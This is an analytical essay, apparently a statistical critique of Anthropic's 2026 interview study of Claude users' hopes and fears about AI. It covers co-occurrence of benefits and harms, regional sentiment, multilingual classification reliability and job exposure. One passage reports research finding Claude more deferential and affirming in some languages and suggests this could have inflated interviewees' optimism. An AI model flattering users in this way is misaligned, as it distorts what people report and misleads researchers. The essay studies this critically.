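Of the 160 people who mentioned support, 60 (about 38%) also mentioned dependence. The "three times" comes from dividing that 38% by the 12% average for everyone, which includes those 160 people. Only 7% of the 840 people who didn't mention support mentioned dependence, so those who mentioned support were about five times as likely as the others to mention dependence.

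Half of those who mentioned dependence also mentioned support, again about three times the average of 16%. Because the ratio is the same in both directions, it can't show which came first. It also includes experiences as well as fears, since 5 of the 12 percentage points for dependence are people who had already seen it.

### The weaker economic link

Anthropic found the weakest link in the economic tension, with "a correlation score of +0.16 vs an average of +0.25". The score appears to be the phi coefficient, a correlation for two yes-or-no facts. It is 0 when the facts are unrelated and 1 when exactly the same people mention both. *What do you want from AI?* cites phi as the measure that the study's appendix uses for these tensions, and the arithmetic fits. If shares *a* and *b* of people mention the two sides, then

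share mentioning both = *ab* + φ × √(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

With empowerment at 28%, displacement at 18% and a phi of 0.16, this gives 0.050 + 0.028 = 0.078, so about 8% of interviewees would have both, compared with 5% by chance. The ratio is about 1.55. Allowing for rounding, that matches the 1.6 at the bottom of Anthropic's published range of 1.6 to 3.0.

The same formula gives a phi of about +0.32 for emotional support and dependence. The other three tensions must then average about +0.26 for the overall mean to be +0.25. Giving each of them that value produces rough estimates for all five:

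| Tension | Raised both sides | Ratio to chance | Raised both, as a share of those who raised either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support and dependence | 6% | 3.0 | 27% |
| Learning and atrophy | 10% | 1.8 | 25% |
| Decisions and unreliability | 13% | 1.6 | 29% |
| Time saved and illusory productivity | 14% | 1.6 | 26% |
| Empowerment and displacement | 8% | 1.6 | 20% |

The tension with the highest ratio therefore involves the fewest people. More than twice as many interviewees mentioned both sides of saving time, but a large overlap was likely there anyway because so many people mentioned time-saving.

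Anthropic says the link between economic gains and economic worries is weak because the people who gain and the people who worry are different groups. This fits the pattern across occupations, where independent workers get most of the gains but worry is found in all of them. However, Anthropic's later economic analysis found that the people with the largest speedups from AI were more worried about job displacement, so gains and fears go together when the gain is speed rather than income.

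Another reason is how the categories are defined. Someone who depends on AI for comfort has nearly always got some comfort from it, so the graduate student's remark about the emotional affair could by itself count as both support and dependence. But people can lose a job to AI without ever having made money with it.

### Whether people divide into camps

All five ratios are well above 1, meaning that people who mentioned a benefit were more likely than average to mention the harm that goes with it. The ratios would be below 1 if AI optimists and pessimists formed separate camps, so the evidence supports Anthropic's claim that they don't.

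But most people who raised a subject raised only one side of it. Even on emotional support and dependence, about 73% did. FLARE Collective's *Anthropic Just Surveyed ~81,000 People About AI* (2026), written for people with AI companions, describes the tension between benefit and risk as "the most common experience" among people who use AI in this way. Anthropic's numbers don't support that, because more than 60% of those who mentioned emotional support said nothing substantive about dependence.

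A looser version of the claim is easy to defend. Since 81% of interviewees said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted and 89% voiced a concern, at least 70% did both. That isn't very surprising, because Claude asked everybody about both.

On the other hand, people may have fears they don't mention in an interview. Claude never asked the people who praised its emotional support whether they worried about dependence. People can report many more fears when asked directly. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, polled US adults in May 2026, and 39% of chatbot users said they were growing overly dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves. Most people in the poll were also generally positive about their own use. Only 17% of people in Anthropic's interviews mentioned cognitive atrophy, but they had to bring it up themselves. The samples and wording differ,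 so the gap doesn't measure how many interviewees kept quiet, but more people probably have both hopes and fears than said so.

People can also feel both and still lean one way. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites a Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer. So 61% picked a side, though someone who is "more concerned than excited" may still be excited about plenty of things. The interviews are better at finding those mixed feelings but worse at showing how many people lean one way overall. For that we would need the whole distribution of Claude's sentiment scores.

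### What else could produce the link

The interviews asked about hopes before worries, which may have produced some of the overlap. Anthropic's main reply is that such an effect should be roughly the same for all five tensions and all groups of people. Instead, the ratio ranges from 1.6 to 3.0, and some tensions are lopsided in certain occupations.

Much of that range comes from how often interviewees mentioned each topic. Half of them mentioned saving time, so no group can be more than twice as likely as average to mention it, and the ratio for that tension can't exceed 2.0. If all five tensions had the same phi of +0.25, their ratios would still run from about 1.5 for time to 2.6 for emotional support. The correlations are a fairer comparison, and they range from +0.16 to about +0.32, so a uniform effect can't explain all of the variation.

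But the order of the questions may not affect every link equally. If you have just told Claude that you want a companion, and it asks what would be contrary to that vision, becoming too attached is an obvious answer. Losing your job to AI is a much less obvious answer if you have just said that you want to start a business, since you may be hoping to leave the job anyway. The order could therefore strengthen the emotional link more than the economic one, which is the pattern Anthropic found.

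Talkativeness is another possible cause. People who write long answers mention more of everything, so benefits and harms will appear together in their interviews even if the two are unrelated. Suppose half of the interviewees are three times as likely as the other half to mention any given subject. Support would come up in 24% of the talkative interviews and 8% of the terse ones, and dependence in 18% and 6%. Both would then appear in 2.4% of all interviews, against the 1.9% expected by chance. That ratio, 1.25, would be the same for every pair of subjects.

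These rates are invented, but a threefold difference in how much people mention is quite large, and it would explain only a small part of the emotional link. It would explain nearly half of the economic link's excess over chance. Anthropic's reply is therefore fairly convincing against talkativeness as an explanation for the strongest tension, but less convincing for the weakest.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that some people talk about a subject and others don't. Suppose only a third of interviewees discussed their emotional lives, and within that third, 48% mentioned support, 36% mentioned dependence, and the two were unrelated. Across all interviewees, 16% would then mention support, 12% dependence, 22% at least one, and just under 6% both. These figures match Anthropic's, including the "three times", even though people in this example who value support are no more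 likely to worry about dependence than others who discuss the subject.

Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion, describing people as organised around what they value, such as financial security, learning or human connection, and as managing hope and fear about those things at once. The co-occurrence figures are good evidence that people are organised this way, since someone who cares about a subject is more likely to raise a hope or a fear about it. They are much weaker evidence that getting a benefit makes a person fear the related harm.

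Anthropic also has a better argument. People excited about emotional support worried more about what would happen if they got it than about being unable to get it, even though enthusiasts might be expected to defend the use they want. Claude's question left room for either answer, and some people did complain about filters that cut off personal conversations. But more worried about becoming too dependent, which suggests they had thought about the drawbacks of what they wanted.

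Anthropic could use the data it already has to compare across tensions, which would help separate these explanations. If people who mention emotional support are also far more likely than average to mention job losses, and not just dependence, then talkativeness explains much of the overlap between hopes and fears. Comparing people who wrote similar amounts would also help.

### Whether people discover the harm by using AI

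Firsthand accounts of a benefit and its corresponding harm are more strongly correlated than anticipated ones. According to *What do you want from AI?*, the appendix gives an average phi of +0.20 for experienced benefits and harms and +0.07 for anticipated ones. Firsthand accounts of emotional support and dependence occur together 4.69 times as often as expected by chance. The essay concludes that people learn about a helpful tool's downsides by using it rather than by predicting them.

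The rise from 3.0 to 4.69 overstates the difference, because ratios can go higher when both things are rarer, and only 13% of interviewees had experienced support and 5% had seen dependence. If the 4.69 compares those two groups, about 3% of interviewees were in both, and the phi coefficient is about +0.33. That is nearly the same as the +0.32 for everyone who mentioned support and dependence, whether or not they had experienced them.

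The other 3% or so of interviewees who mentioned both emotional support and dependence had only anticipated one or both. Few people hoped for emotional support without having received it, so most of this group had probably already been comforted by AI and expected to become dependent on it. People like this do predict that a helpful tool will have a downside for them. Both of the essay's averages leave them out, because one compares experience with experience and the other compares expectation with expectation.

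Other research does connect heavy use with dependence. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) combined an analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, a survey of over 4,000 users, and a 28-day experiment on nearly 1,000 people. Very heavy users reported more signs of dependence in both the platform data and the experiment. This makes it more plausible that the fears in Anthropic's interviews have a real basis, though dependence could cause heavy use as well as result from it.

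Loneliness could also lead people both to value Claude's support and to depend on it. A bereaved woman told Claude that it had unlimited patience to listen to her longing and guilt towards her mother, but that the "fundamental problem" was having no friends or family left to confide in. She had reason to value this support and depend on it before she first used a chatbot. A single interview can't separate the effects of her loss from those of Claude. Doing so takes repeated measurements of the same people, which Anthropic began to collect in 2026 for its study of wellbeing.

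## How answers differed between countries and languages

Most interviewees in each of the twelve regions Anthropic compared seemed positive about AI, from 64% in Western Europe to 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa.

| Region | Interviewees (approximate) | Net positive | Random error (points) | Worried about jobs and the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 75.8% | 1.9 | 18.2% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8,000 | 73.7% | 1.0 | 18.5% |
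| Southeast Asia | 3,000 | 71.7% | 1.6 | 19.3% |
| Middle East | 2,000 | 70.8% | 2.0 | 19.9% |
| North Africa | 1,000 | 69.4% | 2.9 | 18.2% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 69.2% | 1.3 | 21.5% |
| Central Asia | under 500 | 68.9% | over 4 | 15.9% |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | 9,000 | 66.0% | 1.0 | 22.1% |
| North America | 23,000 | 65.5% | 0.6 | 24.6% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 65.5% | 0.9 | 21.9% |
| Oceania | 2,000 | 64.5% | 2.1 | 24.3% |
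| Western Europe | 15,000 | 64.4% | 0.8 | 22.5% |

Anthropic rounded its sample sizes to the nearest thousand, and Central Asia's rounded to zero, which means fewer than 500 people. The random errors estimated from these rounded sizes are small enough to distinguish Sub-Saharan Africa from Western Europe with confidence, but too large to rank the Middle East, North Africa, South Asia and Central Asia against one another.

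Anthropic's chart shows 100% minus the third column's figures under the label "negative sentiment", so it seems to count evenly balanced interviews as negative. The country figures fit this reading. Sim's *81,000 People Share their Views on AI* reports that 63% of interviewees in the UK were positive, 64% in Germany, and 65% in both France and Ireland. Western Europe's "negative" rate of 35.6% leaves 64.4%, which is close to these positive rates and leaves no room for a separate neutral group.

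North America and Western Europe dominate the global average of 67%, but counting all twelve regions equally would raise it only to about 69%.

Anthropic reports that no country falls below 60%. Interviewees came from 159 countries, many of which must have had only a handful. In a country with 50 interviewees and a true rate of 67%, chance alone would push the result below 60% more than one time in ten, so the chart presumably leaves out the countries with the fewest interviewees. Even countries with many interviewees are hard to rank. Sim describes the UK as more sceptical than other places, but Germany is only one point higher, and the random error for the 3,219 British interviewees is 1.7 points.

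### What people wanted in each region

Professional excellence was a popular hope nearly everywhere. Anthropic sums up the other differences by saying that people in richer regions more often wanted AI to manage a complicated life, while people in poorer regions more often wanted it to create opportunities.

Wanting to start or expand a business was especially common in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Interviewees there described AI as a way to work around shortages of money, staff or infrastructure. An entrepreneur in Uganda said that funding is very hard to get from Africa, so the only way into the market is to build a technology that works. Another, in Cameroon, said they couldn't risk many failures, and that AI took 30 seconds to find a payment platform available in their region, which would have taken them a month.

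Learning was the main wish of 14% of interviewees in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% overall. South Asia's figure comes from about 5,000 interviews, but Central Asia's comes from fewer than 500 and has a margin of error of at least three percentage points. The one-point gap between the two regions is therefore too small to show that the wish was more common in Central Asia.

Life management was most popular in North America and Oceania. One healthcare professional in the United States, for example, was caring for dying parents at the height of a demanding career. One interviewee called the problem "cognitive scarcity rather than time poverty".

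East Asia doesn't fit the division by wealth very well. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so the East Asian interviewees were probably mostly from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are rich. Yet 15% of them mainly wanted financial independence, the highest share of any region, compared with about 9% of everyone else. East Asia also had the highest share who wanted personal transformation, at 19%, compared with about 13% elsewhere.

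Anthropic's team found that East Asian answers about money often connected it to family duty. One Korean user needed it for their parents' retirement. Under the one-code rule, a person who wants money to look after their parents could go under financial independence, while a person who wants shorter hours for the same reason could go under time freedom. Some of the regional difference may therefore reflect the means people named rather than their ultimate goals.

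### What people feared in each region

Unreliability, jobs and autonomy were the top concerns in virtually every region. Below them, the regions differ more:

| Concern | Where it stood out | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Oceania 19%, North America 18%, East Asia 12% | 14.7% |
| Surveillance and privacy | Western Europe 17%, East Asia 7% | 13.1% |
| Cognitive atrophy | East Asia 18% | 16.3% |
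| Meaning and creativity | East Asia 13% | 11.7% |

Anthropic concludes that Western users worry about who owns and controls AI, while East Asian users worry more about what using it does to a person. The claim about Western users is well supported, but the claim about East Asian users rests mostly on their mentioning surveillance about half as often as everyone else. They mentioned cognitive atrophy only about two percentage points more often, and loss of meaning one to two points more often. With 10,000 interviewees, these small differences probably aren't due to chance, but the data show more clearly that East Asian users worry much less about surveillance.

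In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of interviewees had no concerns about AI, as did 17% in Central and South Asia. These shares are roughly twice those in North America and Oceania (8%) and Western Europe (9%), so nearly every individual worry is likely to be less common in the first two regions. Anthropic found that people there focused on unreliability and jobs and talked less about abstract issues such as governance, misinformation or existential risk.

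That could reflect their priorities, or simply shorter answers, which give Claude less to code.

### Whether worry about jobs explains the difference

Worry about jobs and the economy was the strongest predictor of a person's attitude toward AI. Anthropic found the same link between regions: a smaller share of people came across as positive in regions where more people raised this worry. The correlation between job worry and the share who were not positive is 0.73 across the twelve regions, and 0.87 without the very small Central Asian sample.

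Job worry can't be the main cause of the gap, though. North Americans raised it 6.4 points more often than Sub-Saharan Africans did, but were 10.3 points less likely to be positive. Even if worry had turned every one of those extra worriers from positive to not positive, it would account for only 6.4 of the 10.3 points. If people who worry about jobs are, say, 15 points less likely to be positive than other people, the extra worry accounts for about one point (15% of 6.4). Most of the gap must come from something that the count of mentions doesn't measure, which could include more intense worry in North America.

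South Asians were almost five percentage points more likely than Western Europeans to be positive about AI, even though similar shares worried about jobs (21.5% and 22.5%). Among respondents who had any concern, South Asians raised jobs slightly more often, at about 26% against 25%.

This is also evidence against one of Anthropic's explanations, that losing a job to AI feels abstract in poorer countries because AI is less widespread at work there. In India, AI is already part of many Claude users' jobs. Anthropic found in its usage data for November 2025 that India's Claude use is concentrated in the states around Bangalore, Hyderabad, Chennai, Mumbai and Delhi. It comes mainly from the established technology workforce, and much of it is software development. These workers have good reason to think about being replaced, and users in their region worried about jobs nearly as much as users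 in Europe. The explanation may work better for Sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America, where worry about jobs was lower.

Anthropic also suggests that people in emerging economies tend to see new technology as a way to get ahead, and the wishes from Uganda and Cameroon fit this. A cheap substitute for a designer or a loan helps someone who can't get either more than it helps someone with a salary and a pension, so optimism in these countries may be a sensible judgment about people's own situation.

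### Who uses Claude in each country

Anthropic's remaining explanation is that Claude's users are early adopters, who are excited about new technology. Users in every region are partly self-selected in this way, so this can explain a difference between regions only if the selection is stronger in some of them. It probably is, because where few people use Claude, those who do are likely to be unusually keen.

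A modest difference in who took part would be enough to explain the gap between Africa and North America, though nobody has measured the real difference. Suppose that Africans and North Americans had the same attitudes, so that a fair sample in either place would be 65.5% positive. If positive people in Africa were 1.65 times as likely as others there to become Claude users and accept the interview, the African sample would be 75.8% positive, the figure Anthropic found.

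Money and access affected who took part. People with free accounts were eligible, so nobody had to pay for a subscription, and one entrepreneur in Nigeria described living "hand to mouth, zero savings". But users still needed a device, a decent connection and some reason to think a chatbot was worth the trouble. In rich countries, many people encounter AI in software they already have. Such reluctant users are probably rarer where getting online costs a larger share of someone's income.

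The regional samples don't match Claude's use either. According to Anthropic, the United States accounts for 21.6% of Claude.ai use, followed by India and then by Brazil, Japan and South Korea, which have similar shares. North America supplied about 29% of the interviews. Canada accounts for some of the difference, and the US figure measures use rather than users, but North Americans may also have been more willing to accept the invitation.

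### What surveys of whole populations found

Polls that don't recruit through a chatbot help to show how much of the pattern comes from who uses Claude. The broadest recent one is *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), for which the American polling organisation Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries that spring. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) reported in *Concern and excitement about AI* that in the median country 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. "More excited" was not the most common answer in any country.

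These results partly match Anthropic's. About half of adults in the United States, Italy and Australia were mainly concerned. In India, 19% were, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The National (2025), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, listed South Korea, India, Israel, Nigeria, Turkey and Japan as the least concerned countries. Indians and Nigerians are therefore less worried than Americans among adults in general as well as among Claude users, so enthusiasm among Claude's early adopters can't fully explain the difference.

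Relative to other regions, Latin America was more positive in the interviews than in Pew's survey, and East Asia was less positive. About half of Brazilian adults told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI, one of the highest shares of any country. In the interviews, Latin America was the second most positive region, and Anthropic put Brazil at 71% positive. Only 16% of South Koreans told Pew they were mainly concerned, the lowest share of any country, yet East Asian Claude users were no more positive than North American ones.

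The East Asian mismatch may come from how the two studies treat mixed feelings. Someone who is equally excited and concerned isn't counted as concerned in a ranking of Pew's "more concerned than excited" answers. Claude would probably score the same person's interview at or near 4, and a 4 doesn't count as positive. A country with many ambivalent people would therefore rank low on concern in Pew's data and low on positive sentiment in Anthropic's.

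Brazil's mismatch looks more like a result of selection. Poushter and colleagues found that in many countries, people who are online almost constantly were less likely to be mainly concerned about AI than people who go online less, and Claude users are presumably online a lot. The size of this gap varies by country. In Greece, 20% of people online almost constantly were mainly concerned, against 52% of those online less often. The age gap in Greece was even wider, at 18% of younger adults and 59% of older ones, while in the United States age made relatively little difference. A sample of young, heavily connected people would therefore make Greeks look far less concerned than they are, and Americans only slightly less. Self-selection usually distorts comparisons less than overall levels, but it can also distort comparisons between countries.

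The wording of the question also matters. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, an eight-country survey from years before ChatGPT, found that people in India, Brazil and Nigeria were more likely than those in developed countries to expect AI to be mostly good for society in the long term. Brazilians can expect this and still dislike the growing presence of AI in their daily lives. Claude's interview began by asking for a wish about the future, which is closer to the older survey's question than to Pew's.

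Online polls share some of the sampling problem in Anthropic's interviews. Ipsos' *Our Life With AI* (2026), commissioned by Google, surveyed roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries online in September and October 2025. An online sample misses less connected people, and it misses many more of them in Nigeria or India than in Canada. Samples can also leave out people who are unfamiliar with AI. All of Claude's interviewees had heard of it, but in the median country of Pew Research Center's survey, 14% of adults had heard nothing at all about it. Gallup, which polls in more than 140 countries, first asks whether people have heard of AI and skips the questions about attitudes for those who haven't.

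Within Europe, the surveys support Anthropic's finding that countries resemble one another. University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes a YouGov survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight countries, including the UK and Hungary. People disagreed sharply about what generative AI means for their job security, but they divided along very similar social lines in each country. Someone's education or occupation may well be a better predictor of their view of AI than which European country they live in.

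### One interviewer in 70 languages

The regional differences might come from how people talk rather than what they think. In some places it is rude to criticise a host, and Claude was both the interviewer and the product being discussed. Politeness would raise both the positive scores and the share of people with no concerns, and the regions with the most positive scores do tend to have more people without concerns. People also differ in how strongly they express the same opinion. If users in one country habitually call a helpful tool "incredible" and users in another call it "quite useful", Claude may score the first group higher. People in India and Nigeria also appear unworried in Pew's results, which is some evidence against this explanation, but they may be polite to pollsters too.

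Claude itself may behave differently in different languages. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined 309,815 conversations in Claude's 20 most common languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, its replies expressed, and the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. They found that Claude was most deferential in Arabic and warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it more often joked and affirmed people's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence.

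An interviewer that praises people's hopes may well get more optimistic answers than one that questions them. If the December interviewer had the same tendencies, some of the optimism in South Asia, North Africa and the Middle East could have come from the interviewer. But the tendencies were measured in ordinary chats with later models, while the interviewer had set questions, which leave less room for variation. The measurement also has weaknesses. A Claude model assigned the labels, and Anthropic couldn't fully rule out that it labels some languages differently, as the technology news site The Decoder points out. The four scales used to compare the languages capture only about 15% of the variation in Claude's values.

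Warmer language in Hindi and Arabic also can't explain why Sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America were the two most positive regions, since most interviewees there presumably wrote in English, French, Spanish or Portuguese. Anthropic could use its existing interviews to separate the effect of language from that of country. If Mexicans and Spaniards who answered in Spanish differ as much as their regions do, language isn't the reason for the gap, but it may be if Indians who answered in Hindi sound much more positive than Indians who answered in English.

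### How well language models code other languages

After the interviews, Claude also classified transcripts in 70 languages, and it will have seen far more text in some of them than in others. Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, contains about 50,000 times as much English (40.6%) as Nyanja, a language of southern Africa (0.0008%), according to figures in *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (2026).

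Evidence on how well models classify text in widely used languages is fairly reassuring. *Right Domain, Wrong Code* (2026) tested how accurately models assign detailed policy codes to about 150,000 passages from political manifestos in 32 languages. Models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families were 0.1 to 1.3 points more accurate outside English, while a Mistral model was 3.0 points less accurate. These figures combine all the languages other than English, so good results in German or Spanish could hide poor results in a less widely used language. Manifestos are also written more carefully than answers typed into a chat window.

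In the same paper, reversing the order of the possible codes changed one small model's accuracy by only 0.3 points but changed 24.1% of its answers. Percentages can therefore be stable even when the code for any one person is close to arbitrary. This instability is tolerable in Anthropic's regional comparisons as long as the errors roughly cancel out in every language.

There is more reason to doubt the results for smaller languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that models' verdicts on the same material changed with the language. The verdicts were much less consistent in languages with little training text, and neither larger models nor multilingual training fixed this. *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026) used models to classify opinions about language in Luxembourgish news comments. GPT-5 did best, but it scored only about 0.60 on a scale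 where 1 is perfect, even with the comments machine-translated into English, which gave its best results.

Both studies used models that newer ones have surpassed, but so did Anthropic's classifiers of 2025 and early 2026. Researchers often don't check how reliably a model judges text in the language they are studying. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study that used GPT-4 to judge Arabic answers. The evidence that GPT-4 was reliable came from an English test, where it agreed with people about 85% of the time, and nobody compared its Arabic judgments with a person's. Anthropic's main text also gives no agreement rates by language.

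The sentiment score is the most exposed to such errors because it requires a fine distinction about a long text. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) had seven models code 121 features of rituals in 567 excerpts. The models did especially badly on longer texts and on features that had to be rated on an ordered scale.

When a model's labeling errors differ by language, they don't average out, and the usual margins of error don't account for them. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) cites statistical work showing that researchers who treat a model's labels as correct can get substantially biased results and misleading confidence intervals. Researchers can address this by having people label a sample in each language, then correcting the totals for the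 errors they find.

Classification errors alone could explain the gap between Western Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa only if Claude had counted as positive about a third of the African interviewees who weren't positive, and had made no such mistake with Europeans. That is unlikely, especially if many of the Africans wrote in English. But an error rate of about one in twenty would be enough to produce a two-point gap between neighbouring countries with different languages, such as France and the UK.

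## What the interviews showed about jobs and productivity, April 2026

Anthropic's March results grouped fear for one's own job with worry about inequality and the economy in general. On 22 April 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Saffron Huang of Anthropic published an analysis that treated fear for one's own job separately. They had Claude search the 80,508 interviews again for signs that people thought their own role was at risk, and compared the results with Anthropic's records of how much of each occupation's work people already do with Claude. About a fifth of interviewees voiced some concern about economic displacement. People in the occupations where Claude does the most work were the most likely to say their own job was threatened.

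### How Anthropic measures a job's exposure to AI

Anthropic calls its measure observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, had introduced it seven weeks earlier as an indicator of which jobs AI might displace. It combines three sources:

- O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in around 800 occupations.
- Ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023 of whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes.
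- Anthropic's own logs of what people ask Claude to do.

A task counts as covered if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. It gets full weight if Claude does the task by itself and half weight if a person and Claude work on it together. Massenkoff and McCrory then average the tasks in each occupation, weighting each by the share of working time it takes up. Here is how that would work for an invented bookkeeping job:

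| Task | Share of working time | How people use Claude for it | Weight | Contribution to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | 40% | They hand over the whole task | 1 | 40 points |
| Writing to clients | 20% | They work on drafts with Claude | 0.5 | 10 points |
| Meeting clients | 40% | They don't | 0 | 0 points |
| Whole job | 100% | | | 50% |

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of US workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, are in occupations that score zero. Computing and mathematical jobs score only 33%, although a language model could in theory speed up 94% of their tasks. Legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checks all limit use. For example, a model could help authorise drug refills, but Massenkoff and McCrory hadn't seen Claude do it.

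For every 10-point increase in an occupation's observed exposure, the US government's independent projection of its job growth to 2034 is 0.6 points lower. The theoretical ratings alone don't correlate with these projections. But the logs cover only Claude, so occupations that mostly use another company's AI will look less exposed than they are.

### Who said their own job was at risk

Anthropic inferred people's occupations from passing remarks and from their answers to the opening question, which asked about their last use of a chatbot. Claude hadn't asked people whether they feared for their jobs, so Anthropic measured job threat by looking for statements that the person's own role was already being replaced or substantially reduced, or soon would be. This separated people worried about their own jobs, such as a software engineer who was "pretty much 24/7 concerned" about eventually losing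 theirs to AI, from people worried about jobs in the abstract, such as a developer who thought AI might replace junior positions.

For every 10-point increase in an occupation's observed exposure, the share of people in it who said their own job was threatened rose by 1.3 percentage points. The invented bookkeepers are 50 points more exposed than cooks, so we would expect about 6.5 more in every 100 bookkeepers to say this. People in the most exposed quarter voiced this worry three times as often as people in the least exposed quarter.

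The share of people who said AI was about to take their job was three times as high in the most exposed quarter as in the least exposed quarter, but both shares must be fairly small. No occupation has an exposure score above 75%, so the most and least exposed jobs are less than 10 points apart in perceived threat on Anthropic's fitted line. If the line describes both quarters reasonably well, the larger share can't be much more than 15%. So even in the most exposed quarter, most people never said this.

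Anthropic concluded that "people's intuitions track the usage data". That may be true, but these results support it less strongly than they appear to, because the two measures aren't independent. Anthropic interviewed Claude users and also calculated exposure from Claude users' conversations. Claude also did much of the classifying for both measures.

Relying on passing remarks could also skew comparisons between jobs. A programmer who last used Claude to fix code will probably spend much of the interview talking about programming, with many chances to mention that the job feels insecure. A cook who last used it to plan a holiday will probably talk about travel, even if they're just as worried about work. People in exposed jobs would therefore mention job threats more often even if everyone were equally afraid. Anthropic could check this by comparing only interviews that discuss work at similar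 length.

An independent survey avoided this problem by asking everybody the same question. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked US workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. Workers in more exposed occupations put the chance at 21% on average, and those in less exposed occupations at 16%. The researchers measured exposure with the theoretical ratings, which don't depend on Claude's logs. So the link between exposure and fear is probably real, though the gap here is much narrower than three to one. That is partly because they compared the upper and lower halves of occupations, which differ less than the top and bottom quarters do.

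Workers needn't have noticed AI's progress in their own job to give answers like these. Programmers read plenty of news about AI replacing programmers.

Anthropic could infer the career stage of about half the interviewees. Among these, people early in their careers were much more likely than senior people to see a threat to their own job. Anthropic put people who used Claude for homework in the early-career group, and many in the senior group had mentioned running a business or hiring staff. Business owners can't be laid off from their own businesses, so this method would make the senior group look more secure even if experience itself made no difference.

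### How much more productive people said they had become

Claude's ratings of productivity averaged 5.1 out of 7, which Anthropic labelled "substantially more productive". Five of the scale's seven levels are gains, and the midpoint, 4, means "moderately more productive". Anthropic redesigned the scale this way to distinguish better between gains, because nearly everyone got a 6 or a 7 on an earlier, ordinary version.

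The 5.1 average also presumably covers only the 58% of people whom Claude could rate. About 55% described a productivity gain and 3% reported no effect or a negative one, while the other 42% gave no clear indication either way. If everyone in that 42% had seen no change, which scores a 2, the overall average would fall to 3.8. That assumption is extreme, since many of them were probably talking about something else, but people are more likely to mention a tool's effect on their work when there is one.

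The largest productivity gains were in the best-paid and worst-paid occupations. High earners still had larger gains than others when Anthropic excluded computing and mathematical jobs, so the result isn't only about programmers. Among low earners, a customer service representative saved time by adapting one reply into another. But some low earners' gains had little to do with their jobs and didn't make that work more productive. For example, a delivery driver was starting an online shop, and a landscaper was building a music app.

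Managers had the highest productivity ratings of any occupational group, mostly because the group included many entrepreneurs building a business with Claude. Without the people who worked alone, managers' ratings were level with those of computing and mathematical workers. Scientists and lawyers reported the smallest gains. One lawyer said they had given the AI very specific rules for reading a legal document, but "it diverges every time".

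Of the users who explicitly mentioned an effect on productivity, 48% described being able to do new kinds of work, which Anthropic calls scope, and 40% described doing the same work faster. An accountant, for example, built a tool that cut a two-hour task to 15 minutes. Someone who called themselves "a non tech guy" said they were now a full-stack developer, meaning they could build every part of a web application.

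Whether scope or speed ranks first depends on how people are asked. Anthropic's June 2026 survey put direct questions to a different group of Claude users, and 86% reported gains in speed, 82% in scope and 69% in quality, while 27% saved money on services they would otherwise have bought. Most people evidently get both speed and scope, and the interviews recorded whichever one they chose to talk about. Scope may have come first in the interviews because new abilities make better stories than saved time.

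### Who keeps the gain

Only about a quarter of the interviews indicated who benefited from the extra productivity. In most of these, people said they themselves benefited, by working faster, being able to do more kinds of tasks or gaining free time. In 10%, employers or clients asked for more work and got it. Smaller shares mentioned benefits to AI companies or thought AI would do more harm than good overall.

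Anthropic warns that people with personal accounts may be more likely than company users to feel that they keep the gains. Someone who pays for Claude and uses it on their own project has no employer to share the gains with. This may also help explain why 80% of senior people said they benefited personally, compared with 60% of early-career people. The senior group includes business owners, who usually keep whatever they save.

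The figures also can't show who will benefit in the long run. For example, a freelancer who finishes a job in half the time benefits only until clients find out and pay half as much.

### Why people who work faster also worry more

Anthropic had Claude rate how much AI had changed the speed of each person's work, on a scale from 1 (much slower) to 7 (much faster), with 4 meaning no change. These ratings had a U-shaped relationship with perceived job threat. People whom AI had slowed down were more likely to feel threatened, and among everyone else, perceived threat rose steadily with the size of the speedup.

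The two ends probably consist of different kinds of people. Some at the slow end were artists and writers who found AI too rigid to help with their own work, but feared that other people's use of it would leave less work for them. People at the fast end had seen how quickly AI could do what they were paid for. If a report that took a day now takes an hour, an employer may ask for more reports or employ fewer people to write them.

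Hartley and colleagues found something similar to the right-hand side of the U among US workers who use AI on the job. Each additional ten hours of use a week went with a 3.2-point higher perceived chance of losing one's job to AI, even among people with similar backgrounds in the same broad occupation. The more fearful half of users were more likely than the less fearful half to use AI for programming (16.9% versus 12.8%) and less likely to use it for writing (33.9% versus 48.5%). The researchers argue that people become afraid when they watch AI do the core of their job, not when it helps them draft an email. But fear could also lead to use, since a worker who expects layoffs has a good reason to learn the new tools.

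### Asking everyone the same questions

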